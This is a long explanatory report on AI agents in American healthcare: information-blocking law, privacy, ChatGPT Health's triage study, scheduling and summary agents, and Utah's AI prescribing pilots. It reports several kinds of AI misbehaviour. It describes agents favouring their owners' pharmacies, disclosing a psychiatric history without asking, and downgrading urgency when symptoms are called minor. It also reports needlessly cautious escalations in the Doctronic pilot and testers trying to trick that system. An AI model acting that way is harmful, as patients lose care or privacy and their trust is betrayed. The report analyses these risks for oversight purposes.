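A health system that blocks patients' agents, one of the two options that Nabile Safdar of Emory Healthcare described, takes a legal risk. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires them or an exception applies. The prohibition covers developers of certified health software, exchange networks and healthcare providers. Developers and networks violate it if they knew or should have known that a practice was likely to interfere. Providers violate it only if they also knew that the practice was unreasonable, which is harder to prove, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* explains.

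In December 2025, the federal health IT office, known as ONC, said in its *FAQ Topics* (2025) that interfering with access by automation technologies, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could implicate the information blocking rules. It reasoned that the definition of information blocking doesn't depend on the means of access. Ten days later, the government proposed adding autonomous AI systems to the definitions of "access" and "use". The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the information blocking definition as written, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

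The final rule, published in October 2026, omitted the proposed AI wording. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that the existing requirements still apply when automated technologies are involved, and that ONC may return to the subject in a later rule. A hospital that shuts out all patients' agents therefore takes a real risk, but the explicit statement about agents is in guidance, and the phrase "could implicate" means the outcome depends on the facts of each case.

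Developers and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and providers can lose Medicare payments. By February 2026, the government had received nearly 1,600 complaints and had opened investigations, according to *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman, 2026).

The law gives a patient's agent only limited protection. It covers access to information, so a hospital that lets an agent read every note but won't let it book appointments has probably not blocked information. It does not cover insurers unless they also belong to one of the groups it names, although separate CMS rules require many public plans to offer an interface for members' apps. Its exceptions also allow genuine security measures, so a hospital could defend a ban on agents that use shared passwords if it tailored the ban to that risk and applied it consistently.

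A patient's agent can also collect records through the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a national arrangement that links health data networks. Under TEFCA's "individual access services", a company proves a patient's identity and requests her records across the network. Participating organisations must generally respond. This helps patients who have records at several hospitals but can log in to only some of their portals. The company that runs the agent must meet the network's identity and privacy obligations.

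ONC had proposed removing the TEFCA manner exception, which in some circumstances lets an organisation answer another participant's request through the network instead of by the route that participant asked for. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, called the exception unnecessary and possibly harmful to participants, but the final rule kept it. The exception doesn't cover requests made through the standard FHIR interface, so a hospital can't use it to turn away an ordinary patient app. TEFCA delivers copies of records, so an agent still needs another route to book appointments or refill prescriptions.

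### Privacy after the records leave the hospital

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the vendors that work for them. Once a hospital sends records to an independent app at the patient's request, HIPAA no longer protects the app's copy. HIPAA can therefore apply when a hospital uses an OpenAI model through its own account, but not when a patient uses the same model on their phone. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that each company sets its own rules for such data because the United States has no general-purpose privacy law. It is harder to tell whether HIPAA covers products from Amazon and CVS, since those companies also run clinics and pharmacies that it does cover.

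In January, OpenAI said it would not train its foundation models on data from ChatGPT Health. Under the November terms that Sada El-Balad describes, this still applies to synced records, but conversations that include them follow the user's general setting for improving models. A patient who discusses a psychiatric note with ChatGPT has to check that setting to know whether the conversation could be used for training. Disconnecting a source deletes its synced data within 30 days, but the conversations stay until the user deletes them.

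The main federal protection for health apps outside HIPAA is the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule. A covered company that discovers a breach must tell affected users, usually within 60 days. ConsumerAffairs' *Health-app privacy rules are changing* notes that a breach can be an unauthorised disclosure to an advertiser as well as a hack. The rule mostly requires notice after a breach and doesn't limit what an app may collect.

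On 9 September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied the rule to health apps, and lawyers disagreed about the effect. National Law Review's *FTC Reverses Course on Health App Privacy* argues that the notification duty no longer applies to these apps. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* explains that the statement was superseded by a 2024 regulation, which expressly covers health apps and remains in force. The FTC's text is the better guide to the law. The critics' argument is stronger on enforcement, because Andrew Ferguson, then a minority commissioner, objected to the broad reading of the rule in 2024.

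Some states go further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act requires consent for many uses of consumer health data and lets residents sue. European and British law protects health data regardless of who holds it, but ChatGPT Health is still available only in the United States.

### Consent to share a psychiatric history

In an invented case, a patient with severe migraine has an insurer that refuses to cover the drug her neurologist prescribed until she tries topiramate, which is cheaper. She attempted suicide years ago, and topiramate carries a warning about suicidal thoughts. She tells her agent to appeal. The agent finds a psychiatric discharge summary in her records, attaches it and submits the form. The insurer approves the drug.

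The patient had agreed to connect her records and had asked for the appeal. Neither instruction shows whether she would rather pay for the drug herself, as some patients would, than let the insurer have that summary. An agent that aims only to win the appeal has a strong reason to include the best evidence, and HIPAA's minimum necessary standard doesn't restrict a consumer app that works for the patient. She also can't take the summary back afterwards, because disconnecting her records from the agent doesn't change the insurer's appeal file.

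For consent to be meaningful, the agent would ask for it just before submission and show the patient the passage, the recipient and the reason. HIPAA's written authorization is a usable model, since it must describe the information, name the recipient, state the purpose and expire. The agent should also offer her a less revealing option, such as a letter in which the neurologist says topiramate is medically unsuitable but leaves out her history. It should tell her before she chooses that this letter may not persuade the insurer.

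The choice also depends on what the insurer already knows. If it paid for her psychiatric stay, it has a record of the stay, and the summary adds detail. If she has changed insurers since then, the agent would reveal the stay to the new insurer.

People stop reading prompts that appear too often, so a developer could limit these questions to sensitive categories such as psychiatry, addiction and reproductive health. But documents that the software classifies as routine can reveal the same facts. A medication list that includes lithium, for example, suggests a psychiatric diagnosis. Showing the patient the whole submission takes more of her time, but it lets her catch disclosures that a category filter would miss.

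### Agents whose owners sell insurance, drugs or care

In the migraine case, the agent at least worked for the patient against the insurer. CVS owns the insurer Aetna, as well as pharmacies and primary care clinics. If an Aetna member used Health100 to contest a refusal, CVS would own both the agent making her case and the insurer that refused it.

CVS's chief executive, David Joyner, told Axios that Health100 could warn someone with diabetes that their blood sugar is rising, remind them to refill their insulin before a trip, schedule an overdue eye exam and point out a cheaper medicine. The patient would benefit from all of this, and CVS could profit from much of it. Their interests conflict when a rival pharmacy has the lowest price or an independent clinic has the earliest appointment. A patient shown only CVS's options may never learn that the agent left the others out.

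Doctors and lawyers owe duties of loyalty to the people they serve. American law imposes no general duty of this kind on companies that run consumer health agents. The FTC can act against deception, but an agent can favour its owner's pharmacy without making a false statement.

Axios raised the issue of trust, given the regulatory and antitrust scrutiny of CVS's combined businesses. Joyner replied that CVS's long relationship with consumers gives it an advantage, and that the platform could become a gateway for competing pharmacies, providers and insurers. That relationship may affect whether people use Health100, but it doesn't determine what Health100 will recommend when their interests conflict with the company's. Admitting competitors would do more to address that conflict, provided the agent showed their prices and appointments on equal terms. There is also a reasonable case for common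 ownership. Aetna, as an insurer, saves money when a member with diabetes avoids the hospital, so it has its own reason to want the eye exam done, although it also saves money when a member gives up on an appeal.

Independent developers have commercial ties too. Pennic reports that OpenAI is supplying computer-use agents to CVS Health and Cigna, while ChatGPT users may ask for help against those companies' insurers. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT favours those companies. An outside tester could check for such bias by comparing an agent's recommendations on pairs of requests that differ only in whether the best option belongs to the agent's owner or one of its business partners.

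### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

Even a loyal agent can misjudge how sick someone is. Days after ChatGPT Health appeared in January, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage, the judgment of how urgently a person needs care. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions from 21 areas of medicine and ran each under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the description included a remark that played down the symptoms. ChatGPT had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department at once. Three physicians set the correct answers.

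ChatGPT Health chose too low a triage level in 52 percent of emergency responses and too high a level in 65 percent of non-urgent ones, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

The paper's peer-review file shows that the emergency figure is based on only four descriptions of two situations: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Of the 64 responses to those descriptions, 33 rated the urgency too low, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In the asthma case, ChatGPT identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, a sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

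The researchers ran a further test on 27 January with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The miss rate across both sets would be about 17 percent, but that number depends just as heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked. A reviewer concluded that the model did better in emergencies than the paper first suggested, and that the test was narrower than its 960 responses implied because most variations barely changed the output. The test does establish a serious failure in a particular type of case, where the danger lies in how the illness is progressing.

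The study also found that the system was more likely to change its triage level when someone called the symptoms minor, but only in borderline cases, where such changes rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent (odds ratio 11.7). About half of these changes were towards less urgent care. Press coverage made the finding sound broader. Tangermann wrote in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies* that the system was almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms after a friend or the patient called them minor, but the odds ratio covers changes in either direction. The effect still matters for proxies, since a relative who runs an agent for someone else may well add a reassuring remark.

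OpenAI replied, in comments Tangermann takes from *The Guardian*, that the researchers had misunderstood how people use the product every day and that its models were still improving. The first objection has some merit, because the test forced a single choice from four options, whereas a real conversation allows follow-up questions and conditional advice. The researchers answered that real users give messier and less complete information, so results outside the test were unlikely to be better. Neither side had data from actual use to settle the question. The test also used January's software, and OpenAI has since released new models.

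The January product could only advise. If it told a man with worsening asthma to see a doctor within two days, he might still talk to his wife, feel worse and call an ambulance. An agent that also books appointments would schedule the visit, and the clinic's confirmation would make the wait seem medically approved. The man would also no longer need to phone the clinic, where a receptionist or nurse might have heard him struggling to breathe. Excessive caution also harms patients, because an agent that books urgent visits for minor complaints takes slots from people who are sicker.

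The model's stated confidence would not have identified the dangerous bookings, because it didn't predict whether the model was right once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. A developer could instead build a check into the booking tool, so that a report of breathlessness or chest pain brings up emergency instructions and a nurse's number before any list of appointments, even when the model had classified the case as safe to wait.

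## Agents in scheduling, medical records and prescribing

The booking tool needs a symptom check just as much when the clinic runs the agent. Health systems have mostly started by using agents for appointments, where staff can usually undo a mistake. They have moved more slowly with records, orders and prescriptions, where a mistake can change a patient's treatment.

### Booking by telephone

A telephone agent converts the caller's speech to text, and a language model works out what the caller wants. The agent asks for a name and date of birth to find the patient in the scheduling system. It then chooses a visit type, which determines the appointment's length and which clinicians can take it. A caller who says "it's my knee again" could need a ten-minute follow-up or a forty-minute first visit with a surgeon. The agent searches for open slots of that type, reads out a few, and writes the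 caller's choice to the calendar, which is the commit action. It should finish by reading the booking back from the calendar, because the conversation alone doesn't show whether the booking went through.

A wrong cancellation usually does more damage than a wrong booking. The freed slot may go to another patient within minutes, and the patient who lost it may wait weeks for the next one. An agent that reschedules should therefore secure the new slot before it gives up the old one.

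Intermountain Health's call-centre AI agents already cancel and reschedule appointments. Intermountain gave Becker's Hospital Review figures on its IT, recruitment, human resources and claims work, but did not report how often the agents made wrong bookings or passed calls to staff. HonorHealth, a health system in Scottsdale, Arizona, uses agents to follow up with patients after discharge and to handle testing before surgery. Its chief transformation officer said that patients accepted the agents surprisingly well and that staff could care for more people, but he gave no error rates either. HonorHealth has not extended the agents beyond those departments.

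Some callers mention a symptom that shouldn't wait for an appointment. The agent then has to stop booking, tell the caller to ring the emergency number if the symptom warrants it, and connect the call to a nurse with a short summary. An agent that relies on a list of phrases will catch "chest pain" but may miss a man who says that an elephant is sitting on him. The reason for a request can also be a warning sign, as when a woman cancels a visit because she is too breathless to drive. An agent that only processes the cancellation would leave her without help. Receptionists miss such remarks too, so a fair test would compare agents and receptionists on the same recorded calls.

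The share of calls that an agent passes to staff is a poor measure of its safety. A low share could mean that the agent handles calls well or that it fails to recognise the urgent ones. A health system would learn more by having nurses listen to a sample of the calls the agent completed alone and count the urgent symptoms it missed.

### Missed appointments and who waits

Clinics lose money when patients don't turn up, so a deployer may set its scheduling agent the goal of filling every slot. The usual method is to predict who will miss an appointment and double-book those patients. Suppose the software predicts that each of two patients has a 40 percent chance of missing a nine o'clock visit. Booking only one of them leaves the slot unused 40 percent of the time. Booking both reduces that to 16 percent if their absences are independent, but 36 percent of the time both turn up and one has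 to wait.

When a patient in that shared slot turns up, there is a 60 percent chance that the other patient will too. If the clinic takes them in random order, she waits on 30 percent of her visits. A patient with a predicted risk of 5 percent gets a slot to himself. People miss appointments because they lack a car, can't leave a shift or have nobody to watch a child, so the longer waits fall mainly on poorer patients. A long wait may also make a patient less likely to come next time, which raises her predicted risk further. The clinic could use the same prediction to offer high-risk patients a lift, a video visit or an evening slot. It could also measure waiting times by patient group, which a target based only on filled slots would not capture.

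Telephone agents could widen or narrow access to care. Rock Health's *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?* notes that many people on Medicaid and many with lower literacy still reach their doctors by phone, so an agent that answers at any hour could help them most. But voice systems still handle accents and variations in language poorly, and may not recognise complex social needs. An agent could therefore have a low average error rate across all callers and still fail the people who depend on the phone.

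### Summaries that enter the record

Stanford Health Care has tested MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafts hospital course summaries, the part of a discharge note that describes the patient's stay for the next doctor. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot on one inpatient unit with 11 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital care. Each night the software, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a first draft from the patient's admission history and latest note. It then revised the draft against the notes in date order, added citations and emailed the result to the physician, who could use or ignore it.

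The agent produced 1,274 summaries over the ten weeks, and physicians used its text in 57 percent of the 384 discharges. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and invented content in 2 percent. They judged that 88 percent had no potential for harm even without editing. One summary received a rating of likely moderate harm, but two independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk.

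These results are encouraging for drafts that a physician reads. The researchers found that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that the omissions didn't change immediate decisions. But the physicians rated less than a tenth of the agent's output, and they were well placed to notice what was missing because they were using the tool on their own unit. A doctor covering for a colleague at the weekend would be less likely to notice.

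The pilot also shows why a hospital should measure time savings instead of asking physicians to estimate them. More than 65 percent of the physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average was 2.9 minutes, which the researchers did not consider significant. Average scores for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, although two of the ten physicians who answered the survey reported more burnout and three reported a higher mental load. The researchers concluded that the tool's main benefit was to reduce mental effort, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few people.

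### How an error spreads through the chart

One type of omission in the Stanford pilot was failing to convey that a diagnosis was uncertain. This can do more harm after the patient goes home. In a hypothetical case, a woman arrives with chest pain. Her doctors suspect a blood clot in the lung and start a blood thinner, but the scan is inconclusive. The summary describes her as "treated for pulmonary embolism", which is true but leaves out the doubt, and the physician signs it.

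Suppose a sentence in a hospital summary wrongly says that a patient had a pulmonary embolism. Her family doctor adds it to her list of diagnoses, and a cardiologist copies that list into his own note. A year later, a gynaecologist refuses her a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen because oestrogen raises the risk of clots. Three doctors' records now contain the diagnosis, which a reader could easily take as confirmation, although all three entries come from the same sentence. If the hospital corrects its summary, the other doctors' notes stay wrong.

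Agents can spread errors in medical records faster because they read old notes to write new ones. MedAgentBrief draws on the physician's latest note, so if a physician pastes the agent's Monday summary into a note, the agent may use its own words as evidence on Tuesday. Citations help readers find the source of a claim, but if the summary was wrong, a citation to the pasted note would appear to support the error. Developers could reduce the problem by marking text that an agent wrote and tracing each claim back to a test result or a clinician's own observation.

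### Orders and the MIRA test

Once a doctor signs an order, other people act on it, often without knowing why the doctor wrote it. A nurse gives the drug, a technician draws the blood, and a pharmacist may check the dose without examining the patient. An agent that could sign orders would start these steps itself.

The evidence here comes from simulation. MIRA, an agent described in *Nature* in 2026, reached the correct diagnosis in 88.9 percent of 574 simulated emergency cases. How dangerous the other 64 or so diagnoses would be depends on whether the agent missed sprains or heart attacks. Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't measure whether an agent's orders are safe. An agent can reach the right diagnosis after ordering unnecessary scans, or reach it too late to help the patient.

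The study also compared MIRA with physicians on the same simulated cases. This makes the comparison more controlled, but it removes much of what physicians use at the bedside, such as the patient's colour, breathing and manner. Physicians may therefore do worse than they would in their own department.

A sandbox, a test environment cut off from real patients, can't show what an order does to a patient. If an agent gives fluids to someone with a failing heart, the patient gets worse and the next decision changes, and a simulator reproduces this only as well as its designers modelled it. A simulator built from past records also lacks results for tests that the original doctors never ordered, and it leaves out practical problems such as lost blood samples, busy scanners and patients who share a surname. A hospital could learn about these problems by running an agent silently alongside its doctors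 and recording its orders without carrying them out.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has allowed software to be used in real prescribing. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend specific rules for a company while the state studies its product. Doctronic, a New York startup that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service, applied to renew existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

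A patient first proves her identity through a service such as CLEAR or ID.me and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and drug, then checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that provides records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The patient answers questions about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent tests and illnesses. If her answers fit the software's guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal. The software is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

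The software must pass a case to a Utah-licensed physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if symptoms suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. When an Axios reporter in Salt Lake City tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the software did not renew it and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, Axios, 2026).

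About 190 drugs are eligible, including vitamin D, antihistamines, antidepressants, birth control pills and the blood thinner apixaban, but not controlled substances or injections. The company charges $4 per renewal and has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The agreement does not require insurance.

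Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Press reports, including Becker's, describe the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would require far more checking. The signed text is more reliable, although the office can amend it in writing.

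Utah also exempted the software from the requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log every decision point, but the patient's next doctor can't open that log like a chart. Unless the patient mentions the renewal, the doctor may learn of it only from pharmacy data.

### What the first five months showed

Utah published results from its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. The software recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. Of the requests passed to a physician, they considered 69 percent appropriate to escalate and 31 percent overly cautious escalations.

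A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. That figure could not be lower than the first one, because the second review could add approvals but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. If the software and the first physician made the same mistake, that mistake would appear in the figures as agreement.

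The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way to know about it. They may also have been inclined to accept its recommendation, a tendency known as automation bias. The state has since started an independent review.

The first phase was too small to show much about rare harm. Even if 250 patients completed it without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

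About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between the software and physicians as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the danger to typical users. Hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

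### The dispute over renewals

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it started. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. For example, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient who comes for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it.

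The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it didn't address the Board's concern about what would happen when that review ended. The state added that it had consulted medical professionals before launch, that later phases would begin only after the software had shown consistent safety, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks.

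Supporters have a stronger argument when they compare the system with current practice. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little review of the individual patient, and a patient who can't get an appointment may simply run out of medicine. Estimates link patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that figure includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a renewal wouldn't help. The pilot's data don't support the claim by another co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

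The two sides come closest to agreeing about missing records. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a blood pressure drug, but not that the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) points out that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills from pharmacy records alone, but concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The memorandum also acknowledges that missing information matters most in chronic disease care, which is Doctronic's intended use.

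The office nevertheless recommended against requiring access to the patient's EHR. It preferred that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and record why any patient declined to share. Requiring access would shut out many patients without a regular doctor, who make up an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults and may gain the most from the service. The office argued that the list of drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it weakened that argument in its own memorandum, where it described kidney tests as relevant for metformin, which is on the list, and asked for blood tests for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

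The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs:

- Doctronic would remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can be dangerous for someone who has developed other heart disease since the original prescription.
- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician.
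- Patients on those three drugs would see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file.
- The software could not renew short courses of steroids.

The office also wanted to remove a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the state later dropped two drugs from the list and set up a working group with the Board.

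The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the Board in June that a tool's agreement with physicians does not by itself show that it is safe to use alone. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence about what the software misses and whether it treats some groups worse. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that vendors may make large changes to a product once people have accepted it. Doctronic's agreement gives some protection, because the company can't renew drugs outside the approved list. But Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI could soon prescribe for conditions such as strep throat and recurrent urinary infections. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that AI could write these new prescriptions safely.

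### The pilots of October 2026

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's software goes further and issues first-time prescriptions. A patient photographs her face from five angles and enters her medical history, then the software scores her acne and chooses among eight creams and gels.

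Utah has changed its approach since Doctronic's launch. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that August AI's pilot adds outside evaluators, better links to patients' records, and a new formula for judging which drugs are too risky. Nolla met with the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

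Nolla also has to meet numerical targets before physicians reduce their checks. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists two: at least 95 percent agreement with the reviewing physicians, and no missed "hard stops", cases in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. The second target matters more, because the agreement rate counts a harmless difference over two creams the same as a dangerous prescription. But the first phase has only 100 patients, so even if Nolla missed no hard stops, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 percent of patients.

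| Company | What the software may do | Physicians check before the pharmacy gets it | Physicians check afterwards | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | First 250 patients | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla Health | Start and renew eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients, two physicians each | All prescriptions for the next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |
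| August AI | Renew non-controlled drugs for stable adults | All refills at first | Later phases, after written approval | Depends on the state's approval |

### What the FDA and state law allow

Utah could suspend only its own rules. Its licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a physician whose name appears on a renewal but who never dealt with the patient. Holland & Knight notes that such agreements do not shield companies or clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care, so an injured patient can still sue.

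Federal law still requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. In Utah's pilots, a clinician's name goes on the prescription even if that clinician has not seen the case before the pharmacy fills it. A company could argue that the name meets this requirement, and an opponent could reply that a prescription without a licensed person's judgment doesn't count as one. Controlled substances such as opioids also come under Drug Enforcement Administration rules, which a state can't waive.

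The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Doctronic's software somewhat resembles such a tool while a physician approves each prescription renewal, but the exemption fits poorly once the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy.

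The FDA has so far left the matter to Utah. In January it declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or might eventually require Doctronic to comply. The FDA's restraint is not approval, and a later administration could reverse it.

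Outside Utah, the first obstacle is usually the state's licensing law. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the chief legal concern is that software would make clinical judgments and prescribe, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states that have passed laws on how far providers may use AI in clinical care. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Pavelle said that Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's. Utah's officials hope that other states will recognise their evaluations, but for now Doctronic's patients must verify that they are physically in Utah before the software will assess a renewal.

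## Agents in prior authorization, claims and appeals

Utah's pilots reduce physicians' checks on AI prescribing in stages. American insurance rules instead mostly let software approve a request for care on its own but require a clinician to make or review a refusal. How well this protects patients depends on what the software does before the request reaches the clinician.

### How a request passes through both sides

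For the woman with the locked knee, the clinic's agent first has to find out whether her MRI needs approval. It looks up her plan and the scan's billing code and checks them against the payer's list. If it wrongly concludes that the scan needs no approval, the payer may refuse the bill afterwards. If approval is needed, the agent finds the payer's criteria, perhaps an X-ray and six weeks of physiotherapy, collects the matching evidence from her chart, and submits the form.

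The payer's software checks her membership and looks for missing fields, then compares the evidence with the criteria. If everything matches, it can approve the scan within seconds. If a document is missing, the software prompts the clinic to send it and puts the request on hold. Other requests typically go to a nurse, who can approve but not refuse them. A nurse who doubts that the scan is necessary passes the case to a physician, who may discuss it with the woman's own doctor in a "peer-to-peer" call.

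If the physician refuses, the clinic can try again with better evidence, or the patient can appeal to the plan. People with private insurance can then ask an independent organisation to review the decision, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from the health policy research group KFF. After the scan, the clinic sends the payer a claim, or request for payment, and the payer reviews the case again. KFF notes that AI tools can help providers assign billing codes that pay more, while insurers use AI in claims reviews and audits to limit spending.

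Before an appeal, a person generally has to decide at only two points. The doctor signs the order, and a clinician makes or reviews any refusal based on medical need. Payers can automate approvals, requests for documents and the return of incomplete forms. If the clinic also lets its agent submit forms, a request can go from signed order to approval without anyone reading it.

### How many insurers use AI

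The best adoption figures come from a 2025 survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of state insurance regulators. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) reports that 84 percent of the companies used AI or machine learning. Among those selling individual major medical insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring it to approve prior authorizations, and 12 percent were using or exploring it to deny them.

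The 84 percent includes uses such as marketing and fraud detection, and the 68 percent includes companies that were only beginning to explore the idea. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), dates the survey to 2024 and gives lower figures for actual use: 37 percent for prior authorization, 44 percent for deciding claims and 56 percent for utilization management in general. The two summaries may not count the same group of companies, but 37 percent is the safer estimate of the share of insurers using prior authorization tools in 2024.

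The survey can't show how many payers use agents now. Machine learning includes older models that only score a claim, and the insurers answered before the computer-use products of 2026 existed. The 12 percent may also leave out companies whose software recommends a refusal to a physician, since they could honestly answer that they don't use AI to deny requests.

Payers have strong reasons to automate more. Private Medicare plans received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations*, an opinion piece on the industry site Insurance Thought Leadership. The largest insurers promised in June 2025 to process requests in real time by 2027, and new federal rules shorten the deadlines for decisions.

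### Why approvals and denials carry different risks

When software wrongly approves a procedure, the payer loses money and the patient may undergo it without benefit, which matters more for surgery than for an MRI. When it wrongly refuses one, the patient waits or goes without, and she usually has to ask for the correction herself.

Patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of coverage refusals, yet Mello and colleagues cite a study of private Medicare plans in which nearly 82 percent of appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't mean that 82 percent of all refusals are wrong. Still, payers cannot treat a lack of appeals as proof that their refusals were right.

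Approvals are also easier to automate, because payers eventually approve most requests and many need only a simple match between the chart and the criteria. Automating them frees reviewers for difficult cases and spares patients a wait. But if software approved every request that contained the right phrases, a dishonest supplier could have an agent write thousands of such requests. The sums involved can be large. Medicare's average spending on skin substitutes, products that cover chronic wounds, rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. A payer that approves automatically therefore needs to check a sample of approvals against the full records.

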